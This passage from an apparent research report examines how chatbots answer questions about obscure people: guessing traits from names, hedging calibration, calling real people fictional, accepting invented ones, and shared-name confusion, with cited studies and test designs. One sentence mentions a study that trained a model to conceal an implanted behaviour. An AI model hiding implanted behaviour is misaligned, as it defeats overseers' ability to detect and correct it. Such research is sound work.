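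However, the test names also included those of people such as Natalie Cook, an Olympic beach volleyball champion. The chatbot called her American under the direct method and correctly called her Australian under the recall method, quite possibly because it recalled Cook herself. So some of the improvement probably comes from recognizing the person, and the same problem affects the earlier 77.6%. The experiment also doesn't show that chatbots recall namesakes without being told to. A reply that uses a namesake's whole biography, and not only her nationality, is a wrong-entity answer.

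### The South African scholar with a view of Central Park

Sioux McKenna studies higher education at Rhodes University in Makhanda, South Africa. For *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), she and a colleague gave ChatGPT the prompt "Please complete the story: Sioux McKenna got out of bed and..." ChatGPT wrote that she lived in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park and had a recurring dream about a mysterious man. In a second session, when McKenna was logged in as herself, the character was a researcher in Makhanda who drank rooibos tea and worked on students' theses.

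The full study collected 96 stories by giving four chatbots two story openings with each of twelve names. It also collected 16 answers to questions about development. Characters with Black African names typically lived in or near townships and dreamed of escaping hardship. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk got a bursary and a detailed plan for an engineering degree.

The New York story shows that a chatbot can invent a home, a social class and a set of worries from a name alone. Because the prompt asked for fiction, the story doesn't show that ChatGPT would state any of these details as fact. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT had any information about McKenna, because the prompt didn't call for it. Even a novelist who knew her well could have put a character with her name in Manhattan. The more accurate second version presumably drew on her account.

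The study also has only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, so nobody can tell how often a second attempt would also have put McKenna in New York. Her first name, Sioux, is also the name of a Native American people and may have suggested an American setting, but the study didn't include another first name with the same surname. McKenna and Tshuma chose the names and interpreted the stories themselves, and they call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive", which seems right. The study is too small to show how common any of these patterns is, but it is a useful source of attributes to count in a larger test, such as townships, bursaries and family sacrifice.

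### The swapped-name test

A tester can isolate name-based guessing by asking the same question about invented names with different cultural associations. Nobody has these names, so a chatbot's answers can't be based on facts about a real person. If an attribute appears much more often with one set of names than with another, the guess is based on the name.

Suppose a tester builds 100 Yoruba-style names and 100 Polish-style ones from real but uncommon parts, with equal numbers of men's and women's names, and searches for real bearers as described earlier. The tester asks "Who is [name]?" once for each, in a new conversation. For every attribute, the measure is

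name effect = share of replies with the attribute for one set − share for the other

These results are invented:

| The reply says the person is | Yoruba-style names | Polish-style names | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 54 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 53 points |
| Polish | 0 of 100 | 41 of 100 | −41 points |
| An academic | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 18 points |
| A footballer | 9 of 100 | 11 of 100 | −2 points |
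| Nothing specific | 38 of 100 | 50 of 100 | −12 points |

The nationality the chatbot guesses here clearly depends on the name. It also guessed "academic" more often for the Yoruba-style names (95% confidence interval about 7 to 29 points), although nothing in a Yoruba name indicates a profession. The name had no apparent effect on guesses of "footballer". The chatbot gave fewer non-answers about the Yoruba-style names, but that difference could be chance, since its interval runs from about −26 to 2 points. The tester should choose the attributes before reading the replies, because a long enough list will always produce a few large differences by chance.

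The guessing rate for invented names also helps to interpret answers about real people. Suppose the obscure real names include 100 Yoruba ones, and 80 of their bearers are Nigerian. If the chatbot guesses "Nigerian" for 54% of the names, as it did for the invented ones, it will be correct for about 43 of the 80 without recognising anyone. A score of 45 would be very weak evidence of knowledge, and a score of 70 strong evidence. This assumes that the chatbot guesses as readily about real names as about invented ones, which is only reasonable if the tester matched the two sets well.

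Combining a first name from one set with a surname from the other also shows which part of the name a chatbot bases its guess on, and what it does when the two parts suggest different answers, as they do for many real people.

### Whether "probably" means anything

If chatbots marked their guesses reliably, guessing would matter much less. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" consistently. The models answered questions from 11 datasets, with instructions to use at most one such phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, the researchers drew more answers to the same question, and a judge model decided which of them contradicted it:

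confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers / number of extra answers)

If three of ten extra answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.7. Averaging this confidence over all sentences that contain "probably" gives the confidence the word stands for in that model and dataset.

These averages were fairly stable within a dataset. On new questions from the same source, they differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, so the same phrase can express different levels of confidence in different subjects. Within a dataset, the averages for different phrases were close together, typically varying by only 8% to 29% of the mean.

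Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most purposes, a labeller should therefore record whether a claim has a hedge rather than grade "perhaps" against "probably".

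Confidence here measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that always guesses from the name "Quarmby" that a person is British will score as confident whether or not the guess is right.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) introduces a method that estimates the probability each hedging phrase should carry from how often the answers containing it are correct. It also reports that models attach substantially different levels of certainty to these phrases than people do. A reader who takes a chatbot's "likely" in its everyday sense can therefore be misled even if the model uses the word consistently.

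One reason may be that models learn hedges partly as a style. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a model's stated confidence imitates the language of its training text and doesn't truly reflect its uncertainty. The 2025 SimpleQA results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, although those models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 instead of putting it into words.

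When a chatbot guesses from a name, one hedge often covers claims with very different chances of being right. In "she may be a British novelist", "British" could be right for 80% of people with such names and "novelist" for 1%. The tester should score the two claims separately, then compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged claims of each kind. Pooling the kinds could make a chatbot's hedges look badly calibrated just because its replies contain more occupations than nationalities.

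### When a guess helps, and whom it misleads

It can be reasonable for a chatbot to guess, provided it says it is guessing. Someone tracing the author of an old letter may not recognise the surname, and learning that it is most common in western Nigeria would help them choose which archives and languages to search. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes also puts a hedged right answer above no answer. Many users would accept the risk of a hedged wrong answer if that kind of guess is right four times in five.

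But the errors fall mostly on the same kinds of people. A guess from the name will usually be right about people whose names are typical of their country, and wrong about migrants, their descendants, and people whose names reflect a former colonial power. Matharu would repeatedly be called Indian. Matharu is harmed by the error, not the user who benefits from the guess, and the user can easily drop the word "may" when passing the information on. Inferring religion or caste is worse, since even a correct guess can expose someone to discrimination.

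A name can also lead a chatbot to judge a person's character. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) replaced the nationalities in questions about national stereotypes with first names. One question is whether Santhosh's home or Hussein's is hard to sell because it smells. There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is "Unknown", one of the three choices.

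Claude Haiku chose a person in about 59% of such cases and GPT-4o in about 3%. When Haiku chose, its answer matched the stereotype about 58% of the time, where 50% would show no leaning. With explicit nationalities, the figure was about 73%. Names therefore triggered some stereotyping, but less than nationalities did. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

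The objections are much stronger for guesses about occupation or personality than for guesses about country of origin. A name gives some evidence of where a person is from, and that guess can be useful. It gives almost no support for an occupation or a personality, so those guesses mainly repeat whatever the training text associates with a group. A chatbot can also describe the name instead of guessing about the person. "I don't know who she is, but Quarmby is a Yorkshire surname" gives the user the same clue as "she is probably British", and it stays true if Quarmby turns out to be Canadian.

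## Real people called fictional, and invented people called real

When a user asks about an unfamiliar name, such as Ilse Quarmby, some chatbots may say that no such person exists or that she is a character in a novel. Chatbots also make the opposite error and describe invented people as real. Reducing one error can increase the other, since a chatbot that rejects more invented names will probably reject more obscure real ones too.

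### Four grades of denial

| Reply | What it claims | Is it false of Quarmby? |
|---|---|---|
| "I know of no such person." | The chatbot has no information about her | No, unless the model can recall her |
| "No such person exists." | Nobody fits the name | Yes |
| "She is a fictional character." | Somebody made her up | Yes |
| "She is a character in *The Saltmarsh Inquest*." | A particular novel contains her | Yes, and it also makes a false claim about a book |

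"I know of no such person" is the only one of these statements that a chatbot can safely make about a stranger. Most people never appear in any training text, so their absence from it is almost no evidence that they don't exist. "There is no record of her" is borderline. It sounds like the result of a search and is false for anyone with a birth certificate, so a labeller should count it as a denial that she exists unless the reply limits the claim to the chatbot's own information.

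Calling Quarmby a fictional character goes further than denying that she exists, because it implies an author and a story. If the chatbot said she came from *The Saltmarsh Inquest*, an invented title, it would be making up a book as well as misdescribing a person. If it named a real novel, it would be giving false information about that novel. A title makes the claim easier to disprove but also more convincing to anyone who doesn't check. Someone who looks for the novel and can't find it may assume that the chatbot only got the title wrong.

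A real person can also be a character in fiction. Cyrano de Bergerac was a seventeenth-century French writer and is also the hero of a play by Edmond Rostand. The reply "He is the hero of a play by Rostand" is correct but incomplete. If the reply is instead "He is a fictional character created by Rostand", it is wrong about the writer. The labeller should check whether the reply rules out a real person.

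Nutter and colleagues' instructions to a judge model include useful rules for other borderline wording. "Not a widely recognized entity" counts as unknown, because it means the entity is obscure. "A hypothetical system" counts as fictional. "Not a real person, but rather a virtual assistant" counts as real, because the chatbot is denying only that the name refers to a person. By the same rule, a chatbot that answers "Quarmby is a place, not a person" isn't calling anything fictional, though it may be describing the wrong entity.

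### The documented cases, and the missing rate

No published study appears to measure how often deployed chatbots call obscure real people fictional, and the best-documented denials are about one of the most famous people in the world.

In October 2025, about five months after Pope Leo XIV was elected, a user mentioned him to ChatGPT, which replied, "Pope Leo XIV does not exist." It suggested that whoever had mentioned Leo might be "using a fictional or speculative scenario", according to National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI*. Claude and DeepSeek also denied his existence that month, while Gemini and Perplexity described him correctly. The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT insisted that Leo's predecessor was still alive.

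Gemini made the error too. In *AI goes to confession*, a blogger describes asking it to check a draft about Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026. Gemini called the pope "fictional/hypothetical" and concluded that the encyclical was "not a real document". While working on the same article, it had also quoted language on sexual abuse that was in the encyclical, then withdrew the quotation as a fabrication when the blogger asked for confirmation. A chatbot can evidently retract a right answer when asked a follow-up question, so a tester should score the first reply before asking anything else.

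National Catholic Register blames training cutoffs, the dates after which a model has no training text. It gives June 2024 for ChatGPT's older model and January 2025 for Claude, both before Leo's election in May 2025. That explanation is convincing. The article also assumes that GPT-5 must know about Leo because it came out after his election, but a model's release date doesn't show how recent its training text is.

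Web search should fix this error, and ChatGPT did find Leo when the reporter told it to look him up. But chatbots don't always search when they need to. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers gave ChatGPT a prompt that Wired had used shortly before and got a different answer. They thought OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in between, and suspected that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

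These cases show that deployed chatbots make the stronger claims, but are a poor guide to how chatbots answer questions about Quarmby. The models' training text contained a great deal about Francis as pope, which conflicted with the claim that there was a new one. In Gemini's answer, Robert Prevost was a real cardinal but had not become pope. Nothing in a model's training text contradicts the existence of a retired engineer.

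Some studies from earlier sections come closer, though none tested little-known private people on a current chatbot. False denials ranged from about 3% of real terms for GPT-3.5 in *HypoTermQA* to 17 of 23 real names for Yi-Lightning, which was asked outright whether they were real. The rate seems to depend heavily on how directly the question suggests that something might be fictional.

The quickest way to get a first estimate of how often chatbots call real people fictional would be to relabel existing replies. Li and Shi have published the nearly 170,000 replies from their recognition test, and a judge model could take those where the person wasn't recognised and mark which ones call the person fictional. The resulting rate would probably be lower than the rate for a plain "Who is she?", because their question included a description of each person.

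### Asking for the probability that something is real

Two studies from 2026 measured how strongly models lean towards "real" or "fictional". The method, which Nutter and colleagues developed, is to ask "Is Emily Roebling real or fictional?", supply the opening words "It is", and read off the probability of each possible next word. The score is

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used it to check whether training a model to accept false facts damages its ability to tell what exists. They made 48 pairs, each with a real entity and a fictional or invented one of the same type. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, before the extra training:

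| 24 entities of each kind | Examples | Average p |
|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Hogwarts, Princess Peach | 0.002 |
| Its real partners | Eton College, Princess Diana | 0.994 |
| Invented for the test | town of Harrowdeen, engineer Nadia Kolvenrust | 0.008 |
| Their real partners | town of Ravenglass, engineer Emily Roebling | 0.946 |

The real partners of the invented names are generally less famous than the real partners of known fiction, and their average is about five points lower. This could be an early sign that the model doubts real things more as they become more obscure. It could also come from a single entity, because if the model firmly called one entity fictional, that would lower an average over 24 entities by about four points.

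The result for the invented names is more informative about Quarmby. The model gave them less than a 1% chance of being real, and for a name like Nadia Kolvenrust it had little evidence except that the name was unfamiliar. If Quarmby is equally unfamiliar, she should score about the same, far below Emily Roebling. Spelling may explain part of the result, since some of the invented names, such as the Zathrian Ocean, look like fantasy. Adding obscure real people to the list would easily settle the question, but nobody seems to have done it.

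For some types of entity, a model's failure to recognize a name is good evidence that the thing doesn't exist. A model's training data will mention every real ocean, so an unfamiliar ocean is almost certainly invented. The same is true of countries and chemical elements, but not of engineers, villages or small companies. Testers should therefore report results for these types separately. A chatbot that denies the existence of unfamiliar engineers as readily as that of unfamiliar oceans is not accounting for this difference.

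Larger models were not always better at rejecting invented names. In a sample of the entities that Nutter and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B gave invented names an average of 6%, while Llama-3.3-70B gave them 21%, even without the four names the researchers had dropped. Both models averaged over 90% for real entities.

A forced choice between two words can also misrepresent what a chatbot would say. For most of the wordings that Nutter and colleagues kept, the two answer words together had a median probability below 5%, so the model would usually have said something else. The researchers therefore sampled whole replies too, and had a judge sort them into real, fictional and unknown. The two methods gave similar results for which versions of a model were better at separating real from unreal, with a correlation of 0.97.

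However, their main figures leave out the replies that the judge marked unknown. These made up 68% of the replies about invented names from one version of Llama after extra training. Leaving them out suits a study of what a model treats as real, but "unknown" is the best answer a model can give about an obscure person when it has no information. A tester who adapts this method should report "unknown" as a third outcome.

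### Recognising a fake and answering anyway

A chatbot may correctly judge that something is invented when asked whether it is real, but still describe it as real when asked a different question. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Shared Imagination* with 13 models, all now out of date. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and marked one answer to each as correct. For half of the questions, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the paragraphs.

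None of the questions had a true answer, so random guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time. Models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on questions written directly and 86% of the time on questions based on a paragraph. The marked answer was often the longest option, but choosing by length could not explain rates that high. Models rarely refused the paragraph-based questions. Even Claude 3 Opus, which answered the fewest, answered 87% of them, compared with 44% of the direct ones.

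The researchers then added a fifth option, that the concept did not exist. They also showed models the paragraphs and asked directly whether each described a real concept. Models identified invented concepts much more often when asked directly than by choosing the fifth option. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a whole paragraph contains more clues than a question does.

A small change of wording can have the same effect on questions about people. In *DecoPrompt*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked Llama 2 13B who invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", a made-up product, and it replied that there was no such thing. When they told it that Alexander Whitley was the inventor and asked for more information, it praised him as a renowned innovator. When they reworded that statement slightly, it said it had no record of him as the inventor.

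So the answer to "Is she real or fictional?" doesn't predict the answer to "Who is she?", and a tester who asks both should report the rates separately. Checking one chatbot with another is also risky, given the agreement between models in *Shared Imagination*. Two chatbots could place Quarmby in the same novel even if that novel doesn't exist.

Newer work shows a similar gap between a model's internal numbers and its answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers separated the two groups perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 of 100 questions about invented things.

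"Perfect detection" overstates the result, because the invented names in the 50-question set were obviously invented. The same kind of signal also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (0.993, where 1 is perfect), so it probably tracks familiarity, like the signals described in the section on refusals.

Galeone and colleagues tried to increase refusals by shifting the model's activity partly towards words such as "No" and "doesn't". The model then refused 73% of questions about things with obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible inventions. It also refused one of 55 questions about real things (1.8%), but with so few questions the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 10%. Their obscure questions were about places like Nauru, and far more has been written about Nauru than about Quarmby. Some of the refusals may also have been flat denials, because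 "No" can begin a sentence such as "No such treaty exists".

### What might cause the error

The simplest explanation for calling a real person fictional is that the model treats unfamiliar names as invented. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers placed 100 statements about fictional or invented things before a question, then asked 21 models whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Models generally stopped accepting more true statements after reading about unfamiliar inventions, such as the city of "Norminsk", than after reading about familiar fiction, such as SpongeBob's city of Bikini Bottom. They often stopped accepting more than half of the statements they had accepted before, and obscure concepts recurred among these. But the task was artificial,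 and no longer accepting a statement is not the same as calling a person fictional.

The matched pairs of obscure and invented names can test whether chatbots call real people fictional because the names are unfamiliar. If so, these claims should also be rarer for better-known people. A stronger test would be to train an open model on a few plain facts about a randomly chosen half of the obscure people. If the model then calls fewer people in that half fictional, with no such drop in the other half, greater familiarity caused the change.

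A model with outdated knowledge can also treat whatever contradicts it as fiction. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer quotes Gemini 3's reasoning while it edited nonfiction about recent events. The model had decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because the date seemed to be in the future. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes similar reasoning, though there the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. A tester could check for this cause by comparing answers about people who became known before and after the training cutoff, with and without the current date in the system prompt. Outdated knowledge should matter little for someone who has been equally obscure for forty years.

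Chatbots are also likely to make errors about real people who appear in novels and films, because much of the text about them may be about the character. A tester could match people who have a well-known fictional portrayal with equally famous people who don't, then compare how often each group is called fictional. Replies that mention both the person and the portrayal should count as correct.

Finally, developers may train chatbots to reject invented names, and the chatbots may then reject real ones too. This effect could depend heavily on the wording of the training examples. If one copy of a model were trained to answer invented names with "I have no information about that name" and another with "That does not exist," both would appear equally good at resisting fakes, but the second would probably deny the existence of more real people. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial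 chatbot, but they can compare successive versions. If a new version more often calls both invented names and obscure real ones fictional, this kind of training may be the cause.

Training can shift these judgements by accident. After Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to conceal an implanted behaviour, the average probability it gave to famous real things being real fell from 91% to about 68%, though the share it called real in sampled replies fell only from 99% to about 95%. Different training, on made-up documents, led the model to give the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

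### Elias Thorne

A model may also connect a name with fiction because chatbots use it so often in stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts as short as "Tell me a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

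The models can't have simply copied their heavy use of the name Elias from their training text. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo, one of the four models. Elias was most common in the stories from the later stages of training, at about 53 uses per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content made a few harmless stories unusually influential, but they haven't tested this.

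The character often has the surname Thorne. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, people began searching for "Elias Thorne" in late 2025, and stories about him have spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Gizmodo reports that Amazon lists an Elias Thorne as the artist on ambient music tracks and the author of several books, including a handbook on alternative cancer treatments.

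A chatbot might tell a real, little-known Elias Thorne that he is a fictional lighthouse keeper or, once models train on the Amazon listings, that he is a health writer. The second description would also be false, and the author in the listings may not exist. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The story study counted only first names, in stories that users had asked for.

To test whether chatbots are more likely to call real people fictional when their first names are common in generated stories, a tester could ask about two groups of obscure real people. One group would be called Elias or Mara, and the other would have first names that are equally common among real people but rare in generated stories. The surnames should be similar in both groups. Elara is a poor choice because so few real people have the name. If a chatbot calls 6% of the second group fictional, the tester would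 need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% in the first.

The Elias Thorne case also shows how an invented name can acquire evidence that looks real, and search can make this worse. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Google's AI Overviews had presented fictional entities from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-writing project, as documented fact. They included a severed head that walks on the seabed and a toaster that makes people talk about it in the first person. The summary about the toaster was itself written in the first person, as the toaster. Futurism, which first reported the errors, found that one summary also recommended an animated video of the head as "highly accurate". The project's website clearly states that its entries are fiction, so a disclaimer at the source may not prevent the error.

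### How many fiction claims are about real people

Suppose users ask a chatbot about 1,000 names, of which 900 belong to real people and 100 are invented. The chatbot calls 54 of the real people (6%) and 50 of the invented ones (50%) fictional. Of the 104 names it calls fictional, 54, or about 52%, belong to real people, so when it calls a name fictional, it is wrong slightly more often than right.

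In general, if r is the share of names that are real, a the rate at which the chatbot calls real people fictional, and b the rate for invented ones, then

share of fiction claims about real people = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

The result depends strongly on what people ask about, even when the chatbot's own behaviour stays the same:

| Real names among 1,000 | Real people called fictional | Invented people called fictional | Share of claims about real people |
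|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 250 | 11% |
| 900 | 54 | 50 | 52% |
| 990 | 59 | 5 | 92% |

In a test with equal numbers of real and invented names, this chatbot would look fairly reliable when it calls someone fictional. Users presumably ask mostly about real people, so the lower rows are probably closer to their experience, but there seems to be no published count of real and invented names in users' questions. The calculation also leaves out established characters such as Sherlock Holmes, who are easy to identify correctly as fictional.

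The rate for obscure people can be much higher than the 6% average. If 700 of the 900 real people are famous and the chatbot never calls them fictional, all 54 errors are about the other 200, a rate of 27%.

When 90% of the names are real, this chatbot would have to call fewer than about 0.3% of real people fictional for 95% of its claims that someone is fictional to be right. If it can't tell obscure people from invented ones, it is unlikely to reach that rate without also losing most of its correct denials. Answering "I know of no such person" instead would replace the 54 false claims with true statements, and the 50 correct denials with weaker statements that are still true.

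A user checking a name from a suspicious email may benefit from a clear warning that the person is invented, and that benefit would be lost. But the chatbot calls real people fictional slightly more often than it correctly warns that someone is invented, so the benefit of a correct warning would have to outweigh the harm of calling a real person fictional. That seems unlikely for private people.

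## Ambiguous names and answers about the wrong person

A chatbot can mislead someone who asks "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" without inventing anything. If the user means another woman of that name and the chatbot knows only the Bristol cellist, it can answer with true statements about the cellist.

### Four ways to handle a shared name

| Reply to "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" | How to recognise it | Is it an error? |
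|---|---|---|
| Asks: "Do you mean the engineer or the cellist?" | The answer to its question would separate the two women | No, unless the user has already said which |
| Lists: "One is a retired engineer, another a cellist." | It presents them as different people | No, if each description is true |
| Picks the better known: "She is a cellist in Bristol." | Every claim fits one woman, and it mentions no other | It depends on the question |
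| Merges: "She is a retired bridge engineer who plays the cello in a Bristol orchestra." | Every claim fits one of the women, but neither woman fits them all | Yes |

Picking one person with the name is the hardest response to judge. Nearly everyone who asks about Neymar means the footballer, so asking "Which Neymar?" would be tiresome. If the user asks about Ilse Quarmby the bridge engineer, a reply about the cellist is clearly a wrong-entity answer. The cellist is a reasonable guess if the user gives only the name, but the chatbot should mention that there may be others. The codebook counts both replies as wrong-entity answers when the test is about the engineer, but the tester should report them separately.

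When a chatbot merges two people who share a name, a labeller who checks one claim at a time can easily miss the error, because each claim is true of one of them. The labeller has to check whether the whole reply fits one person. If a reply describes an engineer who plays the cello, for example, the labeller has to rule out that the engineer does play the cello before counting the reply as a merge.

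Some software checks for shared names before it starts. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that gathers an expert's public work, and gives the example of an economist wrongly combined with a basketball coach of the same name. The tool runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a person, or the tool stops if no user is present.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

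Su and Cardie compared how often models recognise an ambiguous question with how often they ask about it. They took 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions with notes on their possible meanings. The ambiguous questions had about 4.3 meanings each. Some are ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", which could refer to several unrelated characters.

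The models first answered the questions normally. The judge model labelled refusals, clarifying questions and answers, and used a fourth label, "only answered", for answers that came with neither a refusal nor a question. In a separate test, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. These are some of the results without any retrieved text:

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
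|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models recognise ambiguity far more often than they ask for clarification, but the paper's title, *Knowing but Not Showing*, overstates how well they recognise it. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Some of its apparent recognition is just a tendency to call a question ambiguous when asked whether it is.

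Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often when the user's question was clear than when it was ambiguous, so they are not evidence that it detected ambiguity. Testers should therefore compare how often a chatbot asks for clarification about shared names with how often it does so for names with only one known bearer.

When the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, models asked even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

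The four labels don't separate all the ways of handling a shared name. A reply would count as "only answered" whether it listed two Ben Stones, picked one or merged them, so the low rate of clarifying questions doesn't show that models usually picked one meaning. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for shared names, and the models it tested are now old.

Newer models do ask clarifying questions, though not reliably. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave 11 models 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that needed several steps of web searching. They had made 463 of the steps ambiguous, about 2.2 per question, and in 38% of those steps several entities fitted the same description. Without a hint that anything might be unclear, Claude Opus 4.7 asked an average of 0.58 clarifying questions per task, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 0.84 and Qwen3.6-Max 0.07. With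 a hint, the averages rose to 1.05, 1.40 and 0.42.

On the same set of ambiguous steps, models that searched and then asked got past the step 93% of the time. Models that guessed at once succeeded 57% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded 52% of the time. Asking helped partly because a simulated user had a helpful clue ready. Comparing the two kinds of guessing suggests that searching more does not make up for failing to ask, but the difference is small, and models may have searched more on harder steps.

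*InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of 17 models on ambiguous searches, attributes models' failure to ask for clarification to overconfidence rather than a lack of ability. The effect of the hint fits that explanation, but a model could also fail to ask because its training rewarded direct answers.

Failing to ask matters more when the software can act, because it might email the wrong Alex. A controlled test in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that AI agents without special safeguards acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24% to 26% of runs, though they always chose the right tool.

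### The names that clarification tests leave out

The best recent test of clarifying questions, *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), deliberately excludes most of the names this report covers. The researchers gave models ambiguous questions and let them ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. Much of the material came from AmbigDocs, a collection of questions about different entities with the same name, from which the researchers kept 4,836 of 7,220 records.

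The questions they dropped included "What was the profession of Edward Andrews?" and "What was Joseph Fox's profession?", because nothing in the wording shows that the model should ask which person is meant. Several people have each name, but only someone who had seen the source documents would know that, so the questions would mainly test whether the model recognises obscure people. They also dropped "What is Neymar known for?", because one person is much better known by that name than anyone else. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?", since several famous scientists had that surname, and "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?"

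This makes sense for a test of how well models ask, because it would be unfair to mark a model down for not asking when it had no reason to. But a name alone can be a reason to ask. Joseph is a common first name and Fox is a common surname, so someone who knew of no Joseph Fox could still work out that there must be many. "Which Joseph Fox do you mean?" would be a sensible reply. The same question about Ilse Quarmby would be less obviously sensible.

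On the questions they kept, Ta and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended meaning 84% of the time, asking 1.4 clarifying questions on average. K2-V2 asked almost none and succeeded 39% of the time. K2-Think V2 asked more than Gemini, 4.1 on average, but succeeded less often, 74% of the time. These models asked far more often than Su and Cardie's, probably because the filter kept questions with visible ambiguity and the format let the models choose between asking and answering at every turn. The rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot asks when someone just types in a name.

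The filter leaves at least two kinds of names unmeasured: those shared by several obscure people, such as Joseph Fox, and those shared by one famous person and many obscure ones. A tester could ask plain questions about 100 names of each kind, plus 100 rare names for which a thorough search finds only one person. A chatbot that takes account of how common a name is should ask for clarification most often about the first group. If it asks equally often about all three, its requests are probably routine.

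### People mistaken for minerals and places

A name can also be ambiguous between a person and a thing. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples are Albanir, Versache and Adomite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. They then asked twelve models to pick out personal details, as a privacy filter would.

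GPT-5 found 97% of the popular American first names used for comparison but only 72% of the unusual names. It did worst on names that resemble minerals, finding 12% of them. The texts were hard for people too, as volunteers correctly classified about two-thirds of a sample of names that models often got wrong. Pham and colleagues later tested two Gemini 3.0 models, which found 92% to 93% of the unusual names, so newer models have evidently closed much of the gap.

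The study is a poor guide to how often chatbots make this mistake when asked about someone, because "Who is Adomite?" makes it clearer than "traces of Adomite" that the name is a person's, and users ask about most people by first name and surname. It does suggest a useful distinction for labelling. A reply that describes adamite, a real mineral, is a wrong-entity answer, while a reply that describes a mineral called adomite is a fabrication, since no such mineral exists.

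### How web search changes the errors

With web search, a model that has no information about Quarmby can usually find some pages, but they may be about somebody else. If the engineer's only interview is in a newspaper that never went online, a search for her name will find the cellist. The model then has a source and a plausible biography, so it may be less likely to answer that it has no information.

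In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects refusals. They gave ten models 889 questions that had no proper answer because of a false premise, an unknowable fact or missing information. The right response was to point out the problem or ask for clarification. Each model answered the questions once from its training alone and once with up to eight searches of an old copy of Wikipedia.

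With search, each model lost between 20% and 67% of its correct refusals and turned between 4% and 17% of its failures into correct refusals. The net loss was smaller than these ranges suggest, because the models started with more failures than correct refusals. GPT-5.4 lost 36% of its correct refusals and fixed 10% of its failures, but its overall rate of correct refusals fell only from 28.5% to 25.2%. Nine of the ten models did worse with search. Some often used up all eight searches without answering, so not every lost refusal became a false answer.

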